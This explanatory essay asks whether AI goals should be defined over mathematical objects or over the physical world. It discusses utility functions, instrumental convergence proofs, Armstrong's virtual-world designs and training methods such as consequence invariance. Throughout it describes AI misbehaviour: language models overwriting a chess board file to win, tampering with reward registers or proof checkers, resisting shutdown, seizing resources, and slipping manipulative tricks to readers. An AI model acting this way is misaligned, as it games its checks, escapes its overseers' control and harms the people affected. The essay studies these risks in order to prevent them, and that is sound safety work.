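# Should an AI's goals be defined over mathematical objects or over things in the world?

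## What does it mean for a goal to be about mathematics and not about the world?

An AI system's goal is the standard that ranks the results of its choices from worse to better. Designers can define that standard in terms of mathematics, such as finding a proof of a conjecture or returning the value of an expression, or in terms of the world, such as curing a disease or making diamonds. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, hold that mathematical goals are safer or more robust because nothing a machine does to its surroundings can make a false mathematical statement true. Others hold that a goal is worth having only for what it refers to in the world. Most of this dispute is in forum posts, which often use one word for several things, so it helps to define the terms first.

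The usual formal tool is the utility function. Take a set of outcomes, O. A utility function U gives each outcome in O a real number, and a higher number means a better outcome. An agent seldom knows which outcome an act will bring, so it weighs each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

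EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o in O, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A. The agent then picks the act with the highest total.

An AI instructed to win at chess might count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In one position, a cautious move gives it a 30% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 10% of a loss, while a sharp move gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The cautious move has an expected utility of 0.6 and the sharp one 0.55, so the AI plays cautiously. If a draw counts as 0.2 instead, the expected utilities become 0.42 and 0.52, and the AI plays the sharp move, even though a win still ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. The AI's choice therefore depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella and a chance of rain). The instruction "win at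 chess" doesn't specify what a draw is worth, among many other things.

Alignment researchers favour this tool partly because of an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, took from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. An agent that avoids all such losses, he argues, must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Whether real AI systems fit that description is disputed. The important part of the definition here is the set O, which informal discussion tends to skip. The goal is mathematical if the members of O are chess positions, and directed at the world if they are possible histories of the physical world.

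A mathematical object, such as a number, a proof or the output of a program on a given input, is completely determined by its definition, so no physical event can change it. White would still have twenty legal first moves in chess if every chessboard on Earth were burned. An agent that acts in the world also needs a world model, which is an internal description of how things work that it uses to predict the results of its actions. The kinds of things in the model make up its ontology. An ordinary chess engine's ontology has squares, pieces and legal moves, while that of a robot at a tournament might have wooden pieces, a human opponent, a clock and a power cable. The referent of a word, symbol or variable is the thing it stands for. A programmer can intend a variable named "games won" to stand for games won, but the memory holds only a number, and nothing in the computer enforces that intention.

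### Three readings of "win at chess"

On one reading, the goal is about the value of a position in the abstract game. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The same reasoning applies to every later position, so each one is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Computers have worked out these values for positions with up to seven pieces. The starting position also has a value, though nobody knows what it is. The agent cannot raise the value of any position and can only choose moves that lead to positions of higher value. In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this setting as a universe shrunk to a chessboard and two players who stand outside it, with the rules of chess as the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent.

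A second reading treats the agent as a function that takes in a position and returns a move. The goal is for the function to return a best move. This is an output goal, the goal of being a function that returns a given string, whatever happens in the world. It differs from the goal about positions because an agent in a hopeless position can achieve it by returning a best move, even if it then loses the game.

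The instruction might also be about a physical trace, such as a results file that shows a win. We can call this a record goal, meaning the goal that a given string be stored or known somewhere in the physical world.

In ordinary play, all three readings of the goal lead to the same behavior. If the AI has a queen move that gives checkmate, it returns that move, and the program that runs the match makes it on the board, detects the mate and writes "1–0" to the file. This satisfies all three goals, because the position is a win, the function returned the best move and the file shows the right result. Someone could watch ten thousand such games and still not know which goal the machine had. The goals start to lead to different behavior when the game goes badly, and they differ completely once the machine can edit the file.

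| Course of events | Won position | Best move returned | Win on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives mate and the file shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI plays the best moves from a lost position and loses | No | Yes | No |
| The AI gives mate and a disk fault erases the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| From a lost position, the AI returns a blank and writes "1–0" to the file | No | No | Yes |

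Omohundro gives a version of the last case, in which a chess robot has a register that counts its victories. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, a small sub-program can increment the register without the robot playing chess. He compares this to laboratory rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and refused food. His remedy is to write the utility function in terms of what people want to happen in the world, which here means winning real games. This solves the problem with the register, but the goal is still not mathematical, and every trick on Yudkowsky's list remains possible. Omohundro (2008) opens by warning that a chess robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Goals about records are one kind of goal about the world, so the case against them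 is not yet a case for mathematical goals.

The goal about positions must also specify which position is in play. Suppose the designers define it as whichever position the board file describes. The AI can then overwrite the file with a position in which it is winning, as some language models have done in tests when told to beat a chess engine. This changes no mathematical value, since the old position is still lost, but the file now describes a different position. Every term in the specification was mathematical except the reference to the file, and that reference made the goal about the world. To find out whether a goal is mathematical, one has to check that none of its terms refers to a physical thing.

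People have drawn opposite conclusions from the chess example, in large part because they assume a different O. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so a strategy outside the game is "impossible by definition". This is right for a program whose outcomes are positions, but Omohundro was describing an agent that models the effects of its actions in the world. The post also grants that a program whose search space included the wider world could be expected to find Omohundro's strategies.

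A definition cannot show which machine a given training process yields. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when applied to legal chess moves, but only a narrow subset of them still look like it in the real world. In the terms used above, a function on chess positions has infinitely many extensions to a larger set of outcomes, and play on the board does not select among them. The post therefore doubts that a chess bot would ever start pursuing victory in the world. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that he had never heard anyone claim that enough optimisation would make even a chess bot dangerous. In his view, chess systems do pursue goals, but they are safe because they have so few possible outputs that one could list and check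 them all beforehand. Play on the board also cannot show that a system's goal is limited to the board, any more than it can show that the system wants victory in the world.

### Platonism, and the word "Platonic"

Saying that no physical event can affect mathematical objects sounds like a commitment to platonism about mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines platonism as combining three claims: mathematical objects exist, they are abstract (outside space and time, and therefore without causal effects), and they are independent of intelligent agents and their language and thought. Philosophers have long disputed these claims.

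An engineer doesn't have to settle whether mathematical objects exist. The design question requires only that some mathematical questions have definite answers which no physical act can change, and a person can accept that without believing that numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general form of this view truth-value realism, and notes that many nominalists, who deny that abstract objects exist, endorse it at least for basic branches such as arithmetic. They agree that there are prime numbers between 10 and 20, but explain why the sentence is true without assuming that numbers exist. A platonist and a nominalist could therefore agree on the same specification for a chess program, which requires even weaker assumptions than arithmetic because the game is finite and a long enough calculation would settle the value of any position.

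Platonism, if true, does not settle any question about safety either. Although the value of a position has no effects, the computer that calculates it uses power and memory and sends its answer somewhere.

The AI literature uses "Platonic" in three senses, all different from the philosophical one. In *Platonism*, the forum writer quila uses it for systems that either have no goals or have goals only about what to output "in isolation from any world". This excludes any system that tries to get its answer stored in a physical computer's memory. For example, a chess system could qualify if its goal is to return the best move, but not if its goal is to have a win recorded.

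Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Consistent Plato*, applies the word "platonic" to one part of an agent's goal. His example is an agent with the utility v = u − R, where u is an ordinary utility and R is a penalty that depends on the probability estimates of an imagined, more powerful AI. If those estimates come from an actual algorithm that the agent can access, the agent can lower its penalty by rewriting the algorithm. Armstrong suggests treating the algorithm as an approximation to an idealised process, so that the agent tries to minimise the true value of the penalty rather than its recorded value. For example, suppose a referee program scores an AI's chess games. If the AI's goal refers to that program, the AI has a reason to corrupt it. If the goal refers to the rules of chess, which the program only approximates, corrupting the program leaves the AI less informed about its score without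 improving it. The u part of the agent's goal may still be about the world. Armstrong also allows that some processes are "essentially platonic because we can't affect them", which makes the label depend on what the agent can affect, whereas quila's depends on what the goal is about.

The third sense of "Platonic", as in the "Platonic representation hypothesis", has nothing to do with goals. The hypothesis is that as trained networks become more capable, different networks converge on similar learned representations, the patterns of internal numbers that encode their inputs. A person can accept or reject the hypothesis whatever they think of quila's proposal.

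### Four questions in one dispute

An AI whose goal is about mathematics may still behave in ways that affect the world. If a chess engine's goal is to return the best move, bribing its opponent does nothing to achieve that goal, but acquiring more hardware might help it find better moves. Even if such an AI did leave the world alone, that would be reassuring about theorem provers and chess engines but wouldn't show how to get a disease cured.

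It is not known whether human values can be written as mathematics. The rules of chess define winning, but no comparable rules define health or fairness. Some researchers nonetheless hope to construct a formal goal, which is a goal written entirely as mathematics and intended to lead to good real outcomes when an AI pursues it. They could fail to construct one even if mathematical goals are perfectly safe, and they could also succeed but produce an agent that interferes with the world a great deal.

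What makes a goal worthwhile is an ethical question. People buy chess engines to play better or enjoy the game, and abstract positions are of no other use to them. Someone can believe that all value lies in benefits like these and still prefer to give a machine a mathematical goal, just as a patient who cares only about his health may want the lab to care only about his blood count. So the claim that only the real world matters doesn't answer the argument that mathematical goals are safer, though people use it that way.

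A goal about the world needs terms that refer to things in the world. Anyone who wants a machine to make diamonds, or to win an honest game across a table, has to connect a term in the specification to diamonds or to honest games. Programmers have not managed to write such definitions by hand for most of what people care about. Networks trained on large amounts of data form internal patterns that track many ordinary things, and some researchers hope to use those patterns to make the connection. Whether this can work is partly an empirical question, which depends on what the networks learn and on whether a learned concept still picks out the right things once a capable system starts to optimise for it.

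## Would an AI with a purely mathematical goal leave the world alone?

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, is still unproved. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI to settle it and gives every outcome a utility of 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The goal could hardly be more mathematical, but it is useless. The hypothesis has the same truth value, c, in every outcome, so for any act A

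EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · c = c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Searching for a proof, playing solitaire and dismantling the Moon all have an expected utility of c.

It doesn't help if the AI is unsure what c is. An AI that considers the hypothesis 80% likely gives every act an expected utility of 0.8. If a search settled the question, its expected utility would become 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which still averages to 0.8. So the AI has no reason to search and no reason to spare the Moon, and its behavior depends on how its code breaks ties.

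A usable goal has to rank some acts above others. The laboratory can achieve this with an output goal, which makes utility depend on the string that the AI returns. Let utility be V(y), which is 1 if the returned string y is a valid proof or refutation of the Riemann hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. A program can check a formal proof line by line, because it is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. No physical event can change V(y) for a given y, but the AI chooses y, and V differs from one string to another. The laboratory could instead use a record goal, which makes utility depend on what happens to a string in the world. Utility would then be 1 if the laboratory's disk holds a valid proof on 31 December, and 0 otherwise. Most people would probably write down a record goal without thinking, since a laboratory wants a proof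 it can read.

In *Platonism*, quila rephrases the output goal as trying to be the kind of program that would output a given string, and notes that this wording confuses people. A program's code already settles which kind of program it is, so it may seem that the program can't try to be one kind or another. But a chess engine's code and the position also settle its move, and the engine still reaches that move by comparing alternatives, which is all that "trying" to play well means. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what its own program returns, starts from a similar idea.

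### The Riemann hypothesis scenario

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short wiki entry, credits Minsky only tentatively and tells a version in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process.

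The story makes sense if the AI has the record goal. Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of getting a valid proof onto the disk with the laboratory's own machines, and a 0.9 chance if it seizes a data centre. Seizing the data centre then raises its expected utility by 0.3. If there is a probability s that people catch the AI and switch it off before it finds anything, seizing has an expected utility of 0.9(1 − s), which is more than 0.6 as long as s is below one third. An AI that could reduce the risk to 5% would still gain 0.255.

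The problem would remain even if the AI found a proof early. If it is 99.9% sure that the proof on the disk will survive until the deadline, it can still raise that probability by up to 0.001 by guarding the disk, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. This reasoning doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. If the laboratory asked for a soup recipe instead, an AI that was unsure of getting the recipe onto the disk would have the same reason to seize whatever might help.

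*Platonism* likewise argues that if a system with a goal about physical states cannot work out the answer, its best method is instrumental convergence. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who refined Omohundro's argument about chess robots into the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources, staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged.

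Now suppose the AI has the output goal, and its computing budget is part of the definition. Let M be an abstract computer, completely specified by rules, as chess is. The AI is a program that M runs on a fixed input for at most 10^18 steps, and its utility is V(y), where y is the string that M returns. The 0.6 is now the AI's estimate of the chance that a search of this length succeeds. If the AI seizes the data centre, some physical computers will carry out more steps, but this doesn't change what M returns within 10^18 steps, so the chance stays at 0.6 and the AI gains nothing. Planning the seizure would even be a loss, because it uses up steps. If planning took a tenth of the budget and lowered the chance to 0.57, the loss would be 0.03.

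Small changes in the definition bring the gain back. A budget of one hour refers to a physical clock, and a faster machine does more steps in an hour. The gain can also return if the program reads input from outside, as many AI agents do when they send messages and commands and read the replies. Such an agent could have a seized data centre run the search and send back the proof, raising its chance to 0.9 even though its own program still took only 10^18 steps. To rule this out, the definition must fix the machine, the number of steps and everything the program reads.

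The wording of a mathematical goal can also make it depend on a physical machine, as Armstrong found in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* (2016). He considered building a limit on computing power into the goal by asking an AI for the best action "that could be computed by machine A" and telling it that it was machine A. The AI would then avoid modifying itself, since a modified AI might no longer be machine A and could not assume that machine A could calculate whatever it calculated. But it would also have a reason to stop other people from modifying it, and it might set aside part of itself to manipulate the real world for this purpose. Armstrong concluded that the idea doesn't work in that form.

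### What the toy model proves

Minsky's scenario is one case, and Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the general claim in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a formal model of it. Their universe consists of n regions, and each region i has a state s_i. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the current state together determine the next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the actions open to it in a region depend on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions,

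U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

and the agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to region i if U_i has the same value for every state of that region.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" examines when an agent will take resources from a region to which it is indifferent. It defines a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that produces new resources and permanently uses up none. Building solar panels is an example, because a panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. The paper's first theorem is that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. This is a weak result, because other optimal strategies may leave the region alone.

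The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without additional resources. If a cheap lunch in region i would provide enough resources for a strategy that scores more than u there, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from region i scores at most u plus the constant value of region i. A strategy that uses the cheap lunch scores more than u plus the same constant, so a strategy that takes nothing from region i can't be optimal.

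A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. If the state of the region can change its utility by at most Δ, then the agent still takes the resources whenever they are worth more than Δ elsewhere. In the data centre example, the gain from seizing it was 0.3, so the AI would leave it alone only if its utility function valued the data centre's being left alone by at least that much. (The model has no chance in it, but the comparison is the same with expected values.)

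The paper also works through a small example called the Bit Universe. Every region has m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others. Suppose region h counts for nothing and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total. Every optimal strategy then burns all the cells in region h, or all but one, to get energy for making 1s elsewhere. If region h does count for something, the agent turns the cells there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In either case, people living in region h who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would not get it.

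Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several earlier writers. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than force does, which counters Waser and Hall's argument that capable AIs would behave ethically because they benefit from cooperation and trade. The agent also has no reason to pass over a region that yields a net gain in resources just because there are plenty elsewhere, which counters Tipler's argument that resources are so plentiful that AIs would leave humanity alone. Each square metre of the Earth's surface receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight per day and holds around 10^8 joules more in plants and other living matter.

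"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" acknowledges that its theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. It also acknowledges two limits of its model. The agent knows exactly what every strategy will bring, which no real system does, so the model cannot show when a limited algorithm would start to seize resources. The agent also stands outside the universe, which makes it awkward to represent a threat to the agent or an increase in its computing power. The paper suggests that a model of limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power and information about mathematical truths that are hard to compute. This would bring the model closer to Minsky's AI.

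For mathematical goals, the crucial assumption is that utility depends on the final states of regions. An output goal with a fixed budget doesn't have this form, so the model gives no reason to expect such an agent to seize anything. The closest match in the model is an agent that is indifferent to every region. No resources can improve its score, so the second theorem doesn't apply. The first theorem does apply, and every strategy is optimal for this agent, including those that strip a region of its resources. An AI that is indifferent to the world therefore has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't affect its score, even though it has no reason to seize resources.

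### AIs that optimise an invented world

In a short note, quila proposes a research agenda to find methods for ensuring that an AI has no goals about the physical world. Quila's examples of suitable outputs include a proof of a conjecture, the true answer to a question, and the most common next symbol in some world before the system existed. The last example refers to a world, but only to a past that the system can't change. The note doesn't explain how to build such a system, and quila says at the start that two of its four reviewers couldn't interpret it.

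Armstrong's proposals are more concrete. *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a very detailed model of a sealed room that contains a person with advanced cancer, surgical tools, equipment for mixing chemicals and a month's supplies. The AI's preferences concern only this abstract room, and its task is to output commands that leave the person alive and free of cancer. Armstrong expects it to begin by killing the person, exploiting some gap in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The designers would then tighten the definition and run the AI again. After a few rounds they might have a treatment to study and adapt for real patients. Unlike an ordinary box, which tries to cut a machine off from the rest of the universe, this model has, as Armstrong puts it, no "rest of the universe".

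The design would need something close to a perfect model, which for the human patient means emulating a whole brain. Armstrong calls working with a worse model an unsolved problem. One commenter pointed out that if the simulated patient is conscious, Armstrong has designed a torture chamber. Armstrong answered that he hadn't considered this, that safer examples were surely possible, and that some people might volunteer if it meant a cure for cancer.

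In the 2016 post, Armstrong puts the AI inside the virtual world as well and gives it a reason to stop when the real world interferes. The AI considers two hypotheses. Under H1 its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and under H2 random bits in that world sometimes flip, which from the outside means that something physical is disturbing the program. The AI can press a button that shuts everything down. Its utility is

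u* = r^T · ((u | H1) + (2 | H2))

where u is its score in the virtual world, between 0 and 1, T is the time at which it presses the button, and r is a number slightly below 1. If H2 is true, the AI gets 2, which is more than it could ever score by working, and the sooner it presses the button, the less of that it loses.

How suspicious the AI must be before it stops depends on r. Suppose it needs another 100 steps to raise u from 0 to 1, and weighs each term by how likely it thinks the hypothesis is. With r at 0.999, it stops immediately only if it is more than about 83% sure of interference. With r at 0.99, 22% is enough, but a task that takes 100 steps is then worth only 0.37 even without interference, so the AI has a strong reason to rush. Armstrong acknowledges that the formula may involve unfortunate trade-offs and could probably be improved.

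Alex Mennen's proposal for AIs that optimise toy worlds relies on the distinction between a computation and the machine that runs it. Mennen treats the AI and its toy world as abstract computations that people merely simulate and observe. Manipulating these observers into providing more computing power might help the physical copy of the AI, but it would not help the abstract AI, whose world contains no observers or spare computers. The abstract AI would therefore not waste effort on trying, and neither would an accurate simulation of it. Engineers could then copy designs from the toy world, at least where these don't depend on fine physical detail. One worry is that human engineers rely on a great deal of common sense that they never write down, and a toy world would leave most of it out. An AI in such a world could therefore design a bridge that holds every load in the model but that nobody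 could build.

All these designs separate an ideal object from the thing that approximates it, and Armstrong warned in 2015 that designers can confuse the two. In his example, an agent maximises a utility u minus a penalty R, which depends on a set of probability estimates, P. The agent can avoid the penalty even if nobody can tamper with P. It cannot calculate P, so it relies on its own working copy, P′. As the agent improves itself, it can make P′ much better at predicting everything that bears on u without making it any better at estimating the penalty. Suppose a plan has a u of 0.4 and a true penalty of 0.5, but the neglected part of P′ estimates the penalty at 0.1. The agent calculates a net gain of 0.3 and goes ahead, although the true figure is −0.1. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to treat both P and P′ as approximations of the idealised process.

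A proof checker has the same weakness. V is a mathematical function, but the laboratory has a program, V′, that somebody wrote to compute it. If the AI's goal refers to V′, a string that exploits a bug in the program satisfies the goal as well as a proof would. The AI may still leave the world alone, since V′ is a mathematical function too, but the laboratory gets a meaningless string instead of a proof.

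### Hardware, training and readers

An AI with a mathematical goal still runs on a physical machine, and several commenters thought Armstrong's abstract room would fail for this reason. One argued that the AI's motivation includes reality as long as reality has a causal influence on the model. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game. It could trace the other players' addresses, break into their accounts and unsettle them in the chat with embarrassing details about their families.

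Another commenter replied that the game is the wrong comparison. An AI that plays online learns about the world from its inputs, whereas the one in Armstrong's post plans within a fixed model it is given, like a program looking for the shortest path through a maze. On this view, the simulated room is just a very big formal problem. The objector answered that an AI that can't correct its model isn't a very good AI and could never invent a new tool. This seems wrong, because a planner that knows the laws of physics can design a molecule nobody has thought of. A third commenter argued more convincingly that if the AI does learn, or improves itself, somebody has to prove that none of the models it might form will ever represent anything outside the room. He thought this would be at least as hard as confining an AI any other way.

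*Imagine a world where minds run on physics* shows that an AI limited to a single output can still have a goal about the world rather than about its output. The post describes a computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The computer returns one value, which sets off devices that build things on the grid. If its goal is to fill the grid with copies of some pattern, it searches for a value that would do this. If it needs to know something about the grid and has no sensors, it returns a value that gets sensors built. Like a theorem prover, it only returns a value, but its utility depends on the grid.

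In the comments, Nesov observed that this reasoning defines the computer's action as the result of an undisturbed calculation, which in effect assumes that nothing alters the computer while it calculates. This is a serious gap for a computer with a goal about the grid, since something on the grid may damage it before it finishes calculating. It matters much less for an output goal. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the laboratory's computer, the laboratory gets the wrong string, but the output of the abstract machine M does not change. The AI therefore has no reason to protect its hardware or to resist people who want to turn it off. Nesov also warned of an AI that covers the future with problem-solving machinery and never reaches a decision. Like Minsky's scenario, of which it is another form, this requires a goal that more machinery would serve.

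The objection about training is harder to answer, because nobody knows how to install an output goal in a trained system. Training adjusts a network according to scores, and a score is a physical record. A network might aim to return valid proofs, to get one stored on the disk, or just to score highly. As with the three readings of "win at chess", networks with these different aims will all look the same until they can tamper with something. In a note, quila claims that the output goal is an easier target for training than other goals, but leaves the argument for later.

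*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, a research organisation whose staff include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a partial answer. It describes a system that estimates probabilities and is meant to have no preference about how the world turns out. The researchers start from a network with random settings, which has no coherent goals, and try to keep it from acquiring any as it becomes more accurate. They rely mainly on a rule they call consequence invariance, under which no update to the network may depend on what its predictions caused, so training never rewards it for influencing events. This rules out the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system is scored on the results of its actions in an environment.

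Fornasiere and colleagues' system predicts the world, so it doesn't have a purely mathematical goal, but the rule carries over naturally to theorem proving. A checker can score a proof by looking only at the string, so the score doesn't depend on what the proof goes on to cause. This removes any direct reward for acting on the world. However, a network with an output goal would get the same scores as one with a record goal, so the scores can't distinguish them. Fornasiere and colleagues were also still building and testing the components of their system when they wrote the paper, so it is evidence that the method is plausible, but not that it works.

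Even an AI with exactly the intended goal affects the world once people use its output. If that output is a prediction, this can give the AI a reason to steer events. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If it instead publishes 99%, they panic and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error of a forecast p that comes true at rate p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second. A forecaster that minimizes expected error and accounts for its own influence will therefore publish 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "what would be the chance of this event if you were to output q?", for different values of q. They say that ensuring accurate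 answers to such questions remains an open problem.

Mathematical goals have an advantage, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its readers react. But any theorem has infinitely many valid proofs, and an output goal counts them all as equally good, so a very slight concern with the world is enough to decide which one a theorem prover returns. Armstrong describes this weakness in *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, where the AI cares only about events before a time T and people read its output only afterwards. If the AI places even a small probability on valuing what happens after T, it may add a trick to manipulate the readers whenever this doesn't interfere with its goals before T. The remedy is to leave the AI no choice between equally good outputs. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking between equally accurate predictions in a way that ignores the consequences, for example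 by taking the one that commits to least about the future. For proofs, the goal could specify the shortest valid proof, with ties broken alphabetically, though finding it would take far more computation than finding an arbitrary valid proof.

People can also do harm with an answer that contains no trick. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption in use today, even if the program that found it had no harmful goal. In Armstrong's flu example, an AI has to "cure the flu" in a detailed virtual world and designs a virus that makes people almost immune. Real trials go well, so people release the virus, and a few years later it eliminates the flu by killing everyone. The AI had no goals about the real world and was not trying to deceive anyone. Armstrong advises checking that a solution works only in the way people think it does, which is easier when the virtual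 world is very unlike the real one, but answers from such a world are also harder to use.

### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky, takes this trade-off to an extreme. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects that its safety depends on the designers' ability to give it that goal. Alice then assumes that they have failed and tries to make the AI harmless anyway. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, inside three layers of simulation. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on currents in the transistors, and that the AI may be able to deduce a lot from its own code. Alice limits its answers to a few bits, and Bob replies that even that much advice about policy could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

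Alice's last design outputs proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. The proofs use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks them, reports 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite, and nobody ever reads the proofs. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that the design is now useless.

The AI's goal no longer matters much in this design. If the verifier is correct, no AI can get it to report 1 for a theorem that has no proof. A hostile AI can only withhold proofs, so a 0 may mean that the theorem is unprovable, that it is too hard or that the AI declined. A commenter on the entry warns that an AI can still cause trouble by sometimes declining. The commenter adds that people could recover a complete solution to a puzzle by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, or with 0, and so on through the digits. Asking in a fixed order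 also determines which solution they get, provided that the AI never withholds an answer. So the safety comes mostly from the narrow output and the verifier, and a mathematical goal would add protection mainly against an AI that withholds proofs or finds some physical way around the verifier.

Bob complains that the box would not be useful enough, but his standard is high, since he wants an AI that could protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. He grants that the box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. He expects his own field, the theory of safe AI, to gain only a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want and seldom get stuck on a proof. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob refuses, because an AI that can propose a design for another AI has many ways to hide something in that design.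 Arbital concludes that when people explain how they would use a restricted AI to save the world, the plan is often either unsafe or not very useful.

By a more ordinary standard, the box could be quite useful. Claims like "this program never leaks a password" or "these railway signals never let two trains onto the same track" can be stated as theorems about a model of the system, and a reliable 1 would be valuable. Somebody first has to write the theorem and make sure that the model matches the real program or railway. But nobody yet knows how to state "this drug is safe" or "this policy is fair" as a theorem.

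## What have AI systems done when given formally defined tasks?

The AIs in Minsky's story and Armstrong's sealed room are imaginary, but real systems now play games, write programs and prove theorems, and other programs check the results. Their behavior is some evidence about what such systems come to pursue. The most hopeful evidence comes from language models that have not yet been trained on tasks.

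### Prediction without preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point in a document, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training reduces its loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. A model with only this training can explain a contract or write a working program, but given an empty prompt, it produces arbitrary text and doesn't seem to pursue any goal. The forum writer porby's 2023 *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" concludes that a system can be extremely capable without having preferences about the state of the world.

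A goal-agnostic system, in porby's sense, has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it. The utility function that best describes it rewards only how it maps inputs to outputs, which is close to an output goal. That condition is easy to meet. Porby gives the example of a machine that does nothing when its switch is in one position and as much harm as it can when the switch is in the other. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but nobody would want it. So porby also requires that a random sample of the system's behavior have a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser, and compares that chance to guessing a text from its cryptographic hash.

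In chess, a predictor can look as if it has a goal. If it has learned from the games of strong players, it can continue a game at their level and beat most people. The player it imitates acts as if it wants to win, but the predictor would also continue a game between two beginners at their level. porby says that the predictor may also produce a dangerous character if a prompt calls for one.

Training could produce a system with no unconditional preferences by weakening any preference that makes its predictions worse. Suppose a model learns from games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training reduces the effect. As more games, authors and computer programs are added, they have fewer preferences in common, until none remain for the model to hold in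 every context.

Training also doesn't reward the model for steering text toward words that are easier to predict. Suppose the next word in a document is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and that whatever follows a "yes" is easier to predict. Raising the forecast for "yes" to 0.8 would increase the model's expected loss on that word (the average of −ln p) from 0.673 to 0.778. It would not reduce the loss on later words, because the document already settles which word comes next. Fornasiere and colleagues deliberately imposed a similar restriction by barring updates that depend on what a prediction caused.

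The argument is plausible, but the behavior of language models can't confirm it directly. As porby acknowledges, a utility function over inputs and outputs can describe any agent, so finding one that fits a language model shows little. The important question is whether a description with preferences about the world would fit as well. Harmless samples of text are better evidence of a model's typical outputs than of what it would do in rare situations. On the harder questions, porby is about 90% confident but offers no proof, and adds that small experiments could count against the view but couldn't establish it for future models.

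The argument also covers only prediction. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. A predictor rewarded for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode could score higher by steering the text towards easy material. In another of porby's examples, a simulated two-legged figure gets 100 points for reaching a line and nothing otherwise. If a bug in the simulator lets it fly sideways at Mach 7, training would reinforce using the bug. The *FAQ* identifies heavy training on distant rewards as an area of increased risk, because many different goals would earn the same reward and nobody knows which one the model has learned. Elsewhere porby agrees that a system which keeps reaching a distant target despite obstacles behaves as if it wants something, which may not be what its developers trained it to pursue.

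### Palisade's chess experiment

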